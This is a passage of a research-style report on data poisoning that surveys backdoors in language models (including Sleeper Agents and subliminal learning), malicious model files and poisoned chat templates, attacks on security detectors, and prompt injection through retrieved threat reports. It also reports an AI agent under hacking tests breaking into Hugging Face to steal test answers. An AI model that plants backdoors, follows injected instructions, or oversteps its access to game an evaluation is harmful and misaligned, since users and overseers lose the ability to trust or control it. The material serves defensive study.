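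The pretraining results have other limits. Gibberish and a switch to German are simple behaviours that do little harm, and the researchers leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned documents. They tried only three document counts, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

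Follow-up work in 2026 supports the main finding but shows that the number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot with the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned to leak credentials reliably, and success became common from about 1,000. The percentage of poisoned examples did not predict success, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much weaker test than the hundredfold range in the earlier study. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical.

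*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) covers adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. In tests with at most 50 poisoned examples, adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer of them than adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on clean inputs remained between 96.6% and 98.3%. Some of these results come from single runs, but they fit Souly and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn from fewer examples.

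Training a model to perform a harder behaviour can take far more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make agents run an attacker's command even after a full course of later training on clean data. The attack worked when 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, and it worked better on larger models. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the earlier study, the agent ran the command on only about 1% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single run and doesn't show whether the model never properly learned the behaviour or mostly lost it later.

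None of these follow-ups used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The near-constant count is therefore well supported for simple backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but applying it to larger models is an extrapolation.

### When count matters and when share does

A likely reason the number of poisoned documents matters for backdoors is that the trigger almost never appears in clean data. The model learns nothing about the trigger from a billion more clean documents about cooking or football, so they can't correct what it learned from the poisoned ones.

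The share of poisoned records matters when clean records bear on the same inputs. In the moving-baseline example, legitimate traffic pulls the centre back. In label flipping, correctly coded collisions at a junction outweigh a few miscoded ones. The relevant share is the attacker's share of records about that junction, as in the subpopulation attacks described earlier. The clean-label attacks that needed half of the target class follow the same pattern.

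The share of poisoned data also affects how much a model degrades in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) show in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that, under smooth conditions, a small share ε of poisoned data shifts the parameters in proportion to ε but raises the loss on clean data only in proportion to ε². Cutting the share to a tenth therefore cuts the shift to a tenth and the extra loss to a hundredth. The loss rises so little because the clean model is at the minimum of its overall loss, where small parameter changes have little effect on it.

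The same reasoning helps explain silent bias. A model that minimises the loss for a whole city usually doesn't minimise it for any one district. A small shift in the parameters can therefore change a district's loss in proportion to ε, but changes the city-wide loss only in proportion to ε². At low doses, poisoning can thus harm the district much more than the city-wide average.

However, when Halder and colleagues trained real language models with different shares of randomly poisoned text, the loss followed a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time. They attribute this to rare examples that carry a lot of information. In their theory, the power can fall below two, which would make small doses easier to notice than the smooth calculation suggests.

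A planted preference is subtler than a backdoor because it needs no trigger and clean text may discuss the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included praise for one company over a rival. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model favoured that company in 63.7% of new comparisons, up from 52.5%. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models.

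Their results also allow a rough comparison between the number of poisoned tokens and their share of the training data, because they trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter. For the model with 709 million parameters, 0.001% is about 284,000 poisoned tokens, and the preference rose by 11.1 points. For the model with 65 million, 0.01% is about 260,000 tokens, and the preference rose by 9.5 points. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 17.6 and 18.6 points. In both comparisons the shares differed tenfold but the token counts and effects were similar, so the count seems to matter here too. The evidence is thin because it rests on three pairs of companies. Clean text that compares those companies directly is also probably scarce, whereas a city has many clean records of its own junctions.

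Both kinds of limit mainly constrain outside attackers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder could poison the entire dataset, so defences tested only with the usual 5% or less of the data poisoned may fail when the vendor is the attacker.

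## Compromised datasets, base models and software from suppliers

The cheapest published way to poison a vendor's model from outside is through large public datasets, many of which are only lists of links.

### Datasets that change after someone checks them

A large image collection often consists of captions and web addresses, since hosting the pictures would take a lot of storage and might infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the curators looked at them. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses.

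Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought enough expired domains in 2022 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. Carlini and Terzis had already planted a backdoor in an image model by poisoning the same share of a smaller dataset, 300 of its 3 million images.

The 2023 paper also describes an attack on collections that curators copy at set times. The software that makes Wikipedia's regular snapshots copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article minutes before it is copied. Even if a volunteer soon reverts the edit on the live site, the snapshot keeps it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of articles if nothing else prevented it. They didn't carry out either attack.

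Curators have since closed part of this gap. DataComp, a 2023 collection of 12.8 billion image links, lists a hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different hash. Many newer text collections, such as FineWeb (2024), contain the text itself, so users who download a particular version should get the same files each time.

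Many hash mismatches are harmless because websites often resize and recompress images, so a developer who discards every mismatched image loses good data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also points out that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication. If an attacker puts a poisoned page on the web before the curators collect it, the curators will calculate a valid hash for the poisoned version. The attacker may not need many pages, since Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents.

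The same gap can open in a private contract. Suppose the sensor contractor sends the city's vendor links to camera images on the contractor's own server. The vendor checks a sample in March, the contractor replaces the images from one district in April, and the vendor downloads the full set for training in May. Hashes from March would reveal the swap, but the vendor would have had to download every image in March to calculate them, and could then train on that copy.

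### Base models and what survives retraining

*BadNets* (Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a backdoor attack on customers who pay a cloud company to train a model, or download a finished one, and test it only on clean data. A backdoored model for reading American road signs classified more than 90% of stop signs that had a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker hardly changed.

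They then retrained the model to read Swedish signs, as a buyer in another country might. They changed only the last layers, which turn features into a decision. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into features, still reacted to the sticker and disrupted the new decision layers. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the sticker fell by about 25% on average. The damage was less precise than before because the attacker had picked a wrong answer for American signs without knowing about the Swedish task.

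Gu and colleagues also looked at how carefully people checked the models they downloaded. In one public library, they found a popular model whose file didn't match its published hash. None of the users' comments mentioned the mismatch.

What happens if the buyer retrains every layer? Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) analysed this in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Let L_B be the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_F the loss on the buyer's fine-tuning data. One small training step of size η moves the parameters by −η∇L_F, which changes the backdoor loss by approximately

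ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_B · ∇L_F

The buyer's training weakens the backdoor only if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, which makes the product negative. If the buyer's data never contains the trigger, the gradients may be largely unrelated, and the backdoor changes little. An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues penalised negative values of this product while planting the backdoor, using a guess at the buyer's data. In their tests on film reviews, the trigger still worked on nearly every review after fine-tuning.

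Adapters protect the buyer even less, because training them leaves any backdoor in the base model unchanged and only the added parameters can counteract it.

A language model has usually been through a second round of training before a buyer gets it, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether poison from the first round survives the second. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the text poisoned. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the second round. They made the models produce gibberish when the input contained a trigger, reveal the text of their prompts, or favour a product or a false claim. The gibberish attack also survived with only 0.001% of the text poisoned. The attack that failed was meant to make the models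 obey harmful requests, which the second round trains against most directly. This fits the gradient argument.

The favouritism is the closest of these to silent bias, since it needed no trigger. It seems to conflict with Graf and colleagues' finding that clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted preference. The dose may explain the difference, as their result at 0.001% used a hundredth as much poison. This is a guess, because the two teams also trained on different text and measured different preferences.

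In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) failed to remove a backdoor even under conditions that favoured the model's owner. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived both further training on good examples and training in which the researchers searched for bad behaviour and penalised it. The second method mostly taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, which made the backdoor harder to find. The backdoor lasted longest in the largest models. The researchers had full control over fine-tuning when they inserted it, so the result applies more to a malicious or hacked supplier than to someone who adds a few poisoned pages to a web crawl.

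A security provider that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own alerts therefore shouldn't count that as cleaning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and many filter this text for unwanted content first. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can get past such a filter.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on them. After this training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

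The researchers also made a teacher model that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Student models trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a proof that helps explain why. Suppose both start from the parameters θ₀, and the teacher's training has moved it to θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is small. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJd, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step towards the teacher's output, its parameters move by ηεJᵀJd. The part of this movement that lies along d is

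d · (ηεJᵀJd) = ηε|Jd|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, whatever the input was. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher in general, or at least not away from it, and the student can acquire the teacher's preference for owls as well. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the gap between their outputs no longer has this form and the argument fails.

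The proof covers a single small step in which the student sees the teacher's full output, while the experiments used many steps and ordinary text. The effect may also be fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

Suppose the security provider buys alert summaries that another firm generated with a fine-tuned copy of the same open base model. The provider's staff could read every summary and find nothing wrong. They would learn more about this risk by asking the firm which base model it used. However, nobody has shown the effect with a trait as narrow as ignoring one client's alerts.

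### Files that run code when someone loads them

A bad file in a model library can cause two kinds of harm, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists as separate risks. The file may contain a program that runs on the buyer's computer and perhaps steals passwords, even if the model answers correctly or there is no model at all. Or the file may run nothing except a model that gives wrong answers. News reports tend to call either kind of file a "poisoned model".

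Most of the known cases on Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of models and datasets, involve hostile programs. An older way to deliver them uses pickle, a format for saving Python data, including models. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the data, and those instructions can start other programs. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files that had apparently been online for more than eight months. Their makers had deliberately broken the files partway through. Computers carry out pickle instructions in order, so the hostile part ran before the break was reached. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break but didn't flag the dangerous part before it. The company later improved the scanner. The researcher who found the files thought they looked like a test of the method.

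Other attackers rely on the buyer to start the program. In May 2026, someone copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release into a Hugging Face repository with a similar name and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, reported that the repository was among the site's top trending, with more than 200,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and said the attackers had probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. A city vendor that picks base models by popularity could have chosen it.

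On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a smaller case. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent directed by an unidentified person built a fake model that would steal credentials from any machine that loaded it with custom code allowed. The agent's own test run published its passwords 14 seconds after the upload. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second "model" that contained no weights (parameters). Hugging Face gave no warning about it, because the hostile code was in ordinary Python files and there were no pickled weights to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog knew of no real victims.

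TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a separate JFrog finding from the end of that month. At least 3,501 pages led visitors to malware on other sites. The bait was game software, so the finding provides little evidence about the safety of models.

Software for loading models usually has a setting that blocks custom code from a repository. In 2026 this setting, which users reasonably rely on, failed in Diffusers, a widely used library for models that generate images, video and audio. A city vendor might use Diffusers to make training pictures of rare road conditions. The Hacker News describes three flaws, found by Zafran Labs, that let a repository run its own code even with the setting at its safe default. In one of them, the library made two requests to Hugging Face. It checked for custom code after the first and downloaded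 the model with the second, so an attacker who changed the repository between the two could get unchecked code onto the machine. Expired domains leave the same gap, but for years instead of moments. The developers fixed all three flaws in version 0.38.0 in early May, and Zafran published its analysis in late July. A vendor that set up its software in April and had not updated it would still have been exposed when the analysis came out.

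One of the two harms can also lead to the other. Malware on a vendor's training server could change labels or model parameters. Malware that steals the vendor's password for a model library could let an attacker publish an altered model under the vendor's name. Removing the malware would not undo either change.

### Settings that change the answers

A language model's answers depend on its chat template as well as its weights. The template, which comes with the model, is a short script that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives. If an attacker adds a sentence to the template, the model will receive it with every question, and the user won't see it.

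*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. The word "victims" in the title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and downloading a model did no harm by itself.

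All five models were in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. One account had uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. Their templates were clean until 26 November, when the account changed them so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run, which unpacked the hidden program. The other account's three models had no hidden program. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template added an instruction for the model to download and run a script. This would work only if the model was running as an agent with permission to run commands.

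Accounts of the case differ on some details. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) dates the first account's repositories to 22 November and notes that 12 of its 14 were empty placeholders named after models expected soon. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, reports that Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. 黃 also describes the early files as completely clean, but Düzgün found the program was already there before the templates changed. Anyone who downloaded one of those two models before 26 November may therefore still have the program on disk, without the template that activates it.

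These attackers wanted to take over computers, but a template can also quietly bias a model's answers. In the security provider's assistant, an attacker could hide one sentence in the template instructing the model to treat alerts about a certain address as routine, without changing any parameters or running a program. Düzgün cites laboratory tests by Fogel and colleagues (2026) of poisoned templates on 18 models. Some of the templates stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared. Avoiding GGUF removes the hiding place after the weights but doesn't solve this problem, because other model formats also carry templates, usually in a separate file.

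### Why a malware scan can't find biased weights

The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, which offers limited reassurance because the scan counted only what its tool looked for. According to ThreatRoundup, the tool parsed 572,184 chat templates and checked the files for hidden bytes. It didn't test how any model behaved. The five also exclude the 13 repositories from the JFrog case, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days before.

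Malware scanners search for content that does not belong in a model file, such as a known hostile program or an instruction to open a network connection. A biased model contains nothing like that. Suppose the city's ranking model adds a number to each incident's score based on its district, and someone changes the number for one district from the correct −0.1 to −0.9. Both are ordinary numbers that take up the same space in the file, so a scanner cannot determine which is correct. The city could find out only by running the model on incidents with known outcomes. In a neural network, the change would probably also be spread over thousands of parameters, each of which might look normal by itself.

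Düzgün's tool can rebuild an infected file without the hidden program while leaving the weights unchanged. This is sensible for removing malware, but any backdoor in the weights will remain in the cleaned file. Attackers can also hide pieces of a program inside the weights by changing digits that barely affect the model's answers. A scanner that learned to find those pieces would still be detecting a hidden program rather than a backdoor.

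Testing a model's behaviour can also miss an attack if the buyer compresses the model after testing it. Before running a large model on a small computer, people often compress it by rounding its parameters. An attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves after this rounding.

Nobody knows how many public models have deliberately biased weights, and clean malware scans are only weak evidence that the number is low. Buyers can rarely verify a model's origin, either. IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated* cites a 2026 report by the network company Cisco, which found that most model repositories offer no cryptographic proof of who trained a model, what data they used, or whether anyone has changed it since. Developers can sign their models, but a signature would prove only some of these things.

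### Whether the July 2026 intrusion altered hosted models

Someone who broke into the library itself might be able to alter models that thousands of organisations already trust. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had been testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says the agent was trying to steal the answers to the test. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, whose configuration made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run code.

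Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that there was no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company published a longer reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the agent accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and no other customer models or datasets were affected. The agent did write to the library, using public datasets under its own control to pass stolen data out.

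The agent also gained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The software packages that Hugging Face distributes matched their expected hashes. This is stronger evidence than the company has given for hosted models and datasets, for which it has reported only that it found no evidence of tampering.

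Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading such findings too broadly. For example, Hugging Face found no writes to its internal database from the servers it examined, but that finding doesn't cover any other servers. The findings also come from the company that was attacked, with help from outside specialists, and Dubach found no independent results published by 16 August. OpenAI (2026) engaged two AI-safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents behaved, but that assessment wouldn't establish whether any hosted file had changed.

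The evidence so far makes tampering with hosted models unlikely, since the agent seems to have wanted test answers and had no obvious use for a biased model. A buyer who wants more certainty about a model can compare the current file's hash with one from before 9 July, when the campaign began. Anyone who first downloaded the model after that would need to get the earlier hash from someone with an older copy.

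## Poisoning of security-operations models

An attacker who wants to poison a security model may not need to break into a supplier, because attackers produce part of the training data. An IDS learns from network traffic, and intruders send some of it. A malware classifier learns from files that people upload to shared collections, and malware authors can upload files too. A firewall that models normal requests learns from everyone who visits the website. The security provider can't simply drop data from hostile sources, since a classifier that has seen no attacks can't learn to recognise them.

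The labels are also easy to influence. Analysts don't have time to analyze every new file by hand, so vendors often label files using the verdicts of several antivirus engines. An attacker can scan a file with the same engines first and submit it only if it gets the label he wants.

### From spam filters to malware classifiers

In an early example from 2008, Nelson and colleagues designed spam to make a filter block legitimate mail. An attacker could poison that filter just by sending email. In 2009 Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector that watched for unusual surges of traffic across a large network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns behind most of the variation in the data, and flagged whatever didn't fit them. In their attack, the attacker sends junk traffic along one route before the real attack, so that the detector learns to treat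 large swings on that route as normal and is more likely to miss the real surge. In 2010 Kloft and Laskov analyzed the poisoning of detectors whose baseline moves as new data arrives.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2021) describes a backdoor attack on malware classifiers. The attacker gives harmless programs an unusual combination of properties and submits them to the collections that vendors train on. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs harmless, so this is a clean-label attack. The classifier learns to associate the combination with harmless software, so malware with the same combination can later evade detection. The researchers chose the properties using a tool for explaining a model's decisions, which shows what pushes the classifier towards "harmless".

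### Four experiments from 2026

Many intrusion detection systems classify flows, which are statistical summaries of a single network connection. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies flows. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of staged attacks with more than 80 features per flow, and assumed an attacker who can change some training data but can't see the model. The trigger was a changed value in one or two features.

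Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, the amount the paper emphasizes as sufficient, made the trigger work only 28% of the time for password-guessing attacks. The trigger worked 79% of the time at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%. Features that measure the time between packets made the best single triggers. Two features that measure packets per second were weak triggers individually but worked almost every time together, even at the lowest poisoning rates. In the two-feature tests, accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed at about 97%.

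The researchers give no record counts. The public dataset has about 16 million flows, and they trained on 80% of those left after cleaning, so 0.001% would be at most about 130 records and 0.005% at most about 650. Those counts are roughly in line with the 250 documents used to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models. Some of the measured success may not come from poisoning. Spelter and colleagues note that clean models also often change their classification when one feature changes, but the lowest poisoning rate they report results for is 0.0005%, with no clean model for comparison.

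The attacks in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, by Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), were much easier to notice. The researchers tampered with three datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices in four ways and retrained four types of model on each. Flipping labels did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%, a loss that a team would notice in its first routine test. Logistic regression and neural networks were affected most, while two methods that combine many decision trees were affected less. Adding made-up outliers did much less harm. The paper doesn't state what share of the labels the researchers flipped, so readers can't compare the amount of poisoning with that in other studies.

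One of these datasets has 1,048,575 rows, exactly the number that fits below the header of an Excel sheet, so it may be a truncated copy of a larger file. Before any poisoning, a random forest was 99.3% accurate on that dataset but had an F1 score of only 74.2%. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The gap suggests that the model already did badly on rare types of attack.

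Industrial detectors often train only on normal operation, so an attacker can poison them by getting attack readings into data assumed to be normal. This can also happen by accident, for example when an engineer exports a week of sensor records without noticing that it includes an incident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment plant built for research. They added attack readings to the training data, in amounts equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. They then set each detector's alarm threshold and tested it on unaltered data.

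With 1% of the full training set poisoned, or about 2,800 readings, four of the five best detectors lost at least half of their F1 score. The detector that performed best on clean data, a neural network that reads sequences, fell from 0.881 to 0.440. A nearest-neighbour detector, which raises an alarm when a reading is far from its closest training examples, fell from 0.848 to 0.335. When those examples include attack readings, a similar attack is close to them, so the detector treats it as normal.

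PCA and three other detectors that rely on broader summaries of the data lost at most 0.068 in any test, but they were weaker to begin with. Isolation forest, the most stable, lost nothing but missed 42% of attacks even after clean training. A buyer who picks the detector with the best score after clean training might therefore get one of the most fragile.

Most web firewalls block requests that match known attacks. Some also learn an allowlist, a set of rules for what each field of a web form may contain, and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) tests what happens when a firewall learns these rules from live traffic. The attacker needs no special access, only requests that get past the existing firewall, because the system then records them as legitimate.

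In one test, the system learned the rule for a username field from 990 legitimate requests plus the attacker's. With two poisoned requests (0.2% of the training data), the rule let in 17% of the test attacks on average. With five (0.5%), it let in half, and with ten (1%), it let in all of them. The rule blocked no legitimate usernames in the test, so users would have had no reason to complain. The rule for a comment field let in 30% of attacks even without poisoning, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

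The proposed defence applies several checks, including one that allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values entered in that field. It blocked every test attack on the username and comment fields when up to 10% of the data was poisoned. It also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment, far above the 5% limit the researchers had set.

| Study | Data | What the attacker can do | Share poisoned | Effect | On ordinary inputs |
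|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelter and colleagues | Staged network attacks | Change training records | 0.001% to 0.005% | Trigger hides 28% to 100% of password-guessing attacks | Accuracy stays at about 97% |
| Wulnye and colleagues | Traffic from connected devices (three datasets) | Flip labels, alter or add records | Not stated | Accuracy falls by up to 40% | The same loss |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Research water plant | Add attack readings to normal data | 1% | Four of eleven detectors lose half or more of their F1 | The same loss |
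| *WAPP* | Practice web application | Send requests that pass the existing firewall | 0.2% to 1% | 17% to 100% of test attacks get in | No legitimate usernames blocked |

Across the studies, attacks disguised as normal data did more harm than noise. Flipped labels were more damaging than made-up outliers in the device traffic, and noise added to the water plant's normal readings had little effect. The type of model also made a large difference. Methods built on decision trees were among the more stable in both studies that compared models, and neural networks did worse.

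That ranking could change if the attacker knows which detector is in use. PCA was one of the most stable detectors in the water-plant study, yet Rubinstein and colleagues had designed an attack that defeated it. The contamination in the water-plant study was random or followed a simple rule, and did not exploit how any particular detector works.

### Assistants that read threat reports

Attackers can also target the security provider's language-model assistant. An intruder could publish a threat report that describes their own server as part of a well-known company's update service. If the provider's software adds the report to the retrieval store, the assistant may label connections to that server as harmless when an analyst asks about them. Deleting the report is enough to correct the next answer, whereas a model trained on corrupted data would itself need repair.

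A false report that the assistant retrieves can still corrupt training. If an analyst trusts the assistant's answer and closes the alert as a false alarm, that verdict becomes a label for the next version of the ranking model. Deleting the report won't correct the label. The provider would have to find every case in which the assistant used the report, which it can do only if the assistant logs the documents it retrieves.

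*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a related system. Its store held 2,000 labelled descriptions of network traffic instead of threat reports. For each new flow, a language model read the five most similar descriptions and decided whether the flow was benign or one of nine types of attack. The researchers added copies of attack descriptions to the store with the label changed to "benign".

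The F1 score fell from 0.270 to 0.265 with 1% poison (20 documents), 0.225 with 10% and 0.167 with 30%. One or two poisoned documents had no effect. The defence moves a document down the list if its label doesn't match its content. The researchers report that it "recovers" between 100% of the clean score at 1% poison and 57% at 30%, but by the same measure the undefended system keeps 62% at 30%. The defended system did slightly worse than the undefended one at every poison level from 5% upwards, because moving suspicious documents also displaced useful ones.

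They also hid instructions in a retrieved document, such as an order to call the traffic benign. When the model read that document alongside four clean ones, the instruction changed its verdict in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases. When it read only that document, the instruction changed its verdict in 35% to 55% of cases. The defence only reorders documents, so it had no effect when there was just one. This suggests that an assistant should draw on several independent reports, though that helps little if an attacker can publish several of their own.

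These figures are little evidence of how a useful assistant would behave, because the one tested was so weak. A standard tree-based classifier scored 0.678 on the same flows. In a separate test, the five retrieved descriptions included the right type of traffic only 19% of the time, while five picked at random from the store would be expected to include it about 41% of the time.

The result for one or two documents is also an average over 499 flows, but an intruder cares only about the flows from their own attack. Zou and colleagues, whose method Apurba and colleagues borrowed, planted five texts for each question they wanted a model to get wrong, and usually succeeded even when the store held millions of texts. Five documents tailored to one intrusion could be the only five the assistant retrieves for it, yet hardly change the average.

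### Old data, easy access and impossible traffic

The datasets are old and artificial. The plant readings and the retrieval study's traffic date from the mid-2010s, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 comes from a staged network. Liu and colleagues found labelling errors in that dataset in 2022, so even the "clean" models had learned from some wrong labels. Accuracy is also a poor measure on such data. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 97.47% accurate on the retrieval study's dataset, because that share of its flows is benign. These problems cast little doubt on whether a model can learn a backdoor, but the number of records needed could be quite different on a live network with more varied traffic.

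The way researchers split the data can also exaggerate an attack's effectiveness. Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge that, for ten of their eleven detectors, consecutive readings could land in different parts of the split. An attack on the plant lasts many readings, so some readings planted in the training data probably came from the same attack as readings in the test data. The nearest-neighbour detector may have failed partly because its training data contained near-copies of the test attacks. Poisoning would probably be less effective for an attacker who can't rehearse the exact attack in advance.

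Most of the studies also assume that the attacker can write to the training data. This is realistic for the web firewall, which learns from anyone who sends a request. An intruder can also easily generate a few hundred flows, but the security provider's analysts and software label them. Spelter and colleagues don't say whether their poisoned records carry false labels, which greatly affects how hard the attack would be. For the retrieval store, Apurba and colleagues treat 1% to 5% poison as plausible for a partly compromised feed and 30% as a stress test.

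Some of the attacks may not be possible in real traffic. In the backdoor study, the search for triggers changes one number in a flow's summary and keeps the rest fixed, even though the numbers depend on each other. The packet rate is the number of packets divided by the duration, so making a connection last longer must also change its packet rate, its packet count or both. One of the strongest triggers uses the gaps between packets returning from the other end, which an attacker doesn't fully control. Industrial data has similar constraints, because a tank can't empty while every sensor on its outlet shows no flow. A working attack would have to produce packets or readings that meet these constraints, and it might then need more poisoned samples or fail.

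The firewall tests are more realistic but very small. If a test finds no false alarms among 15 legitimate requests, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18%. The problem is visible in the comment field, where the unpoisoned rule blocked none of 15 legitimate comments in one test and 13 of 50 in another.

### Confirmed cases in security products

The best-documented attacks outside the laboratory are cruder than most of these experiments. In 2018 Elie Bursztein of Google described at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", which gave the filter false labels. His account documents the attempts, but not how much extra spam got through.

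MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, gives more detail on the VirusTotal incident mentioned earlier. Someone put a ransomware sample through a program that rewrites code and uploaded many of the resulting variants. Several antivirus vendors labelled them as the original sample's ransomware family, although most of the files wouldn't run. These broken files contaminated the shared data, but the incident isn't evidence that any customer's antivirus product later missed an attack.

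False labels can also spread between vendors without any attack on a model. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it made harmless files and marked ten of them as malicious on VirusTotal. Within about ten days, up to 14 other vendors were flagging them too. Some may have copied the verdict, and such copying would put false labels into any training set built on vendors' verdicts.

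None of these cases involves a backdoor or a bias against one client's network. Those attacks would be the hardest to notice, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

### The claim that adversaries already poison training data

The Australian Cyber Security Centre makes the stronger claim in its supply-chain guidance that a joint report confirmed attackers "are already poisoning AI training data". It adds that other 2025 research identified several organisations as victims, but names neither source in the text.

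The joint report is probably *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 information sheet by NSA and its partners. The Australian centre co-wrote it, so the centre would be citing its own work. The sheet asserts that malicious actors use data poisoning but describes no incident. Its most concrete material, on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots, comes from the 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who didn't carry out either attack. Elsewhere the sheet calls these methods "viable threats", a much weaker claim than "already poisoning".

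The other research may be a survey for IO, a compliance company also known as ISMS.online. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports that 26% of the 3,001 US and UK security managers surveyed said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That would be about 780 organisations, compared with a handful of documented cases worldwide.

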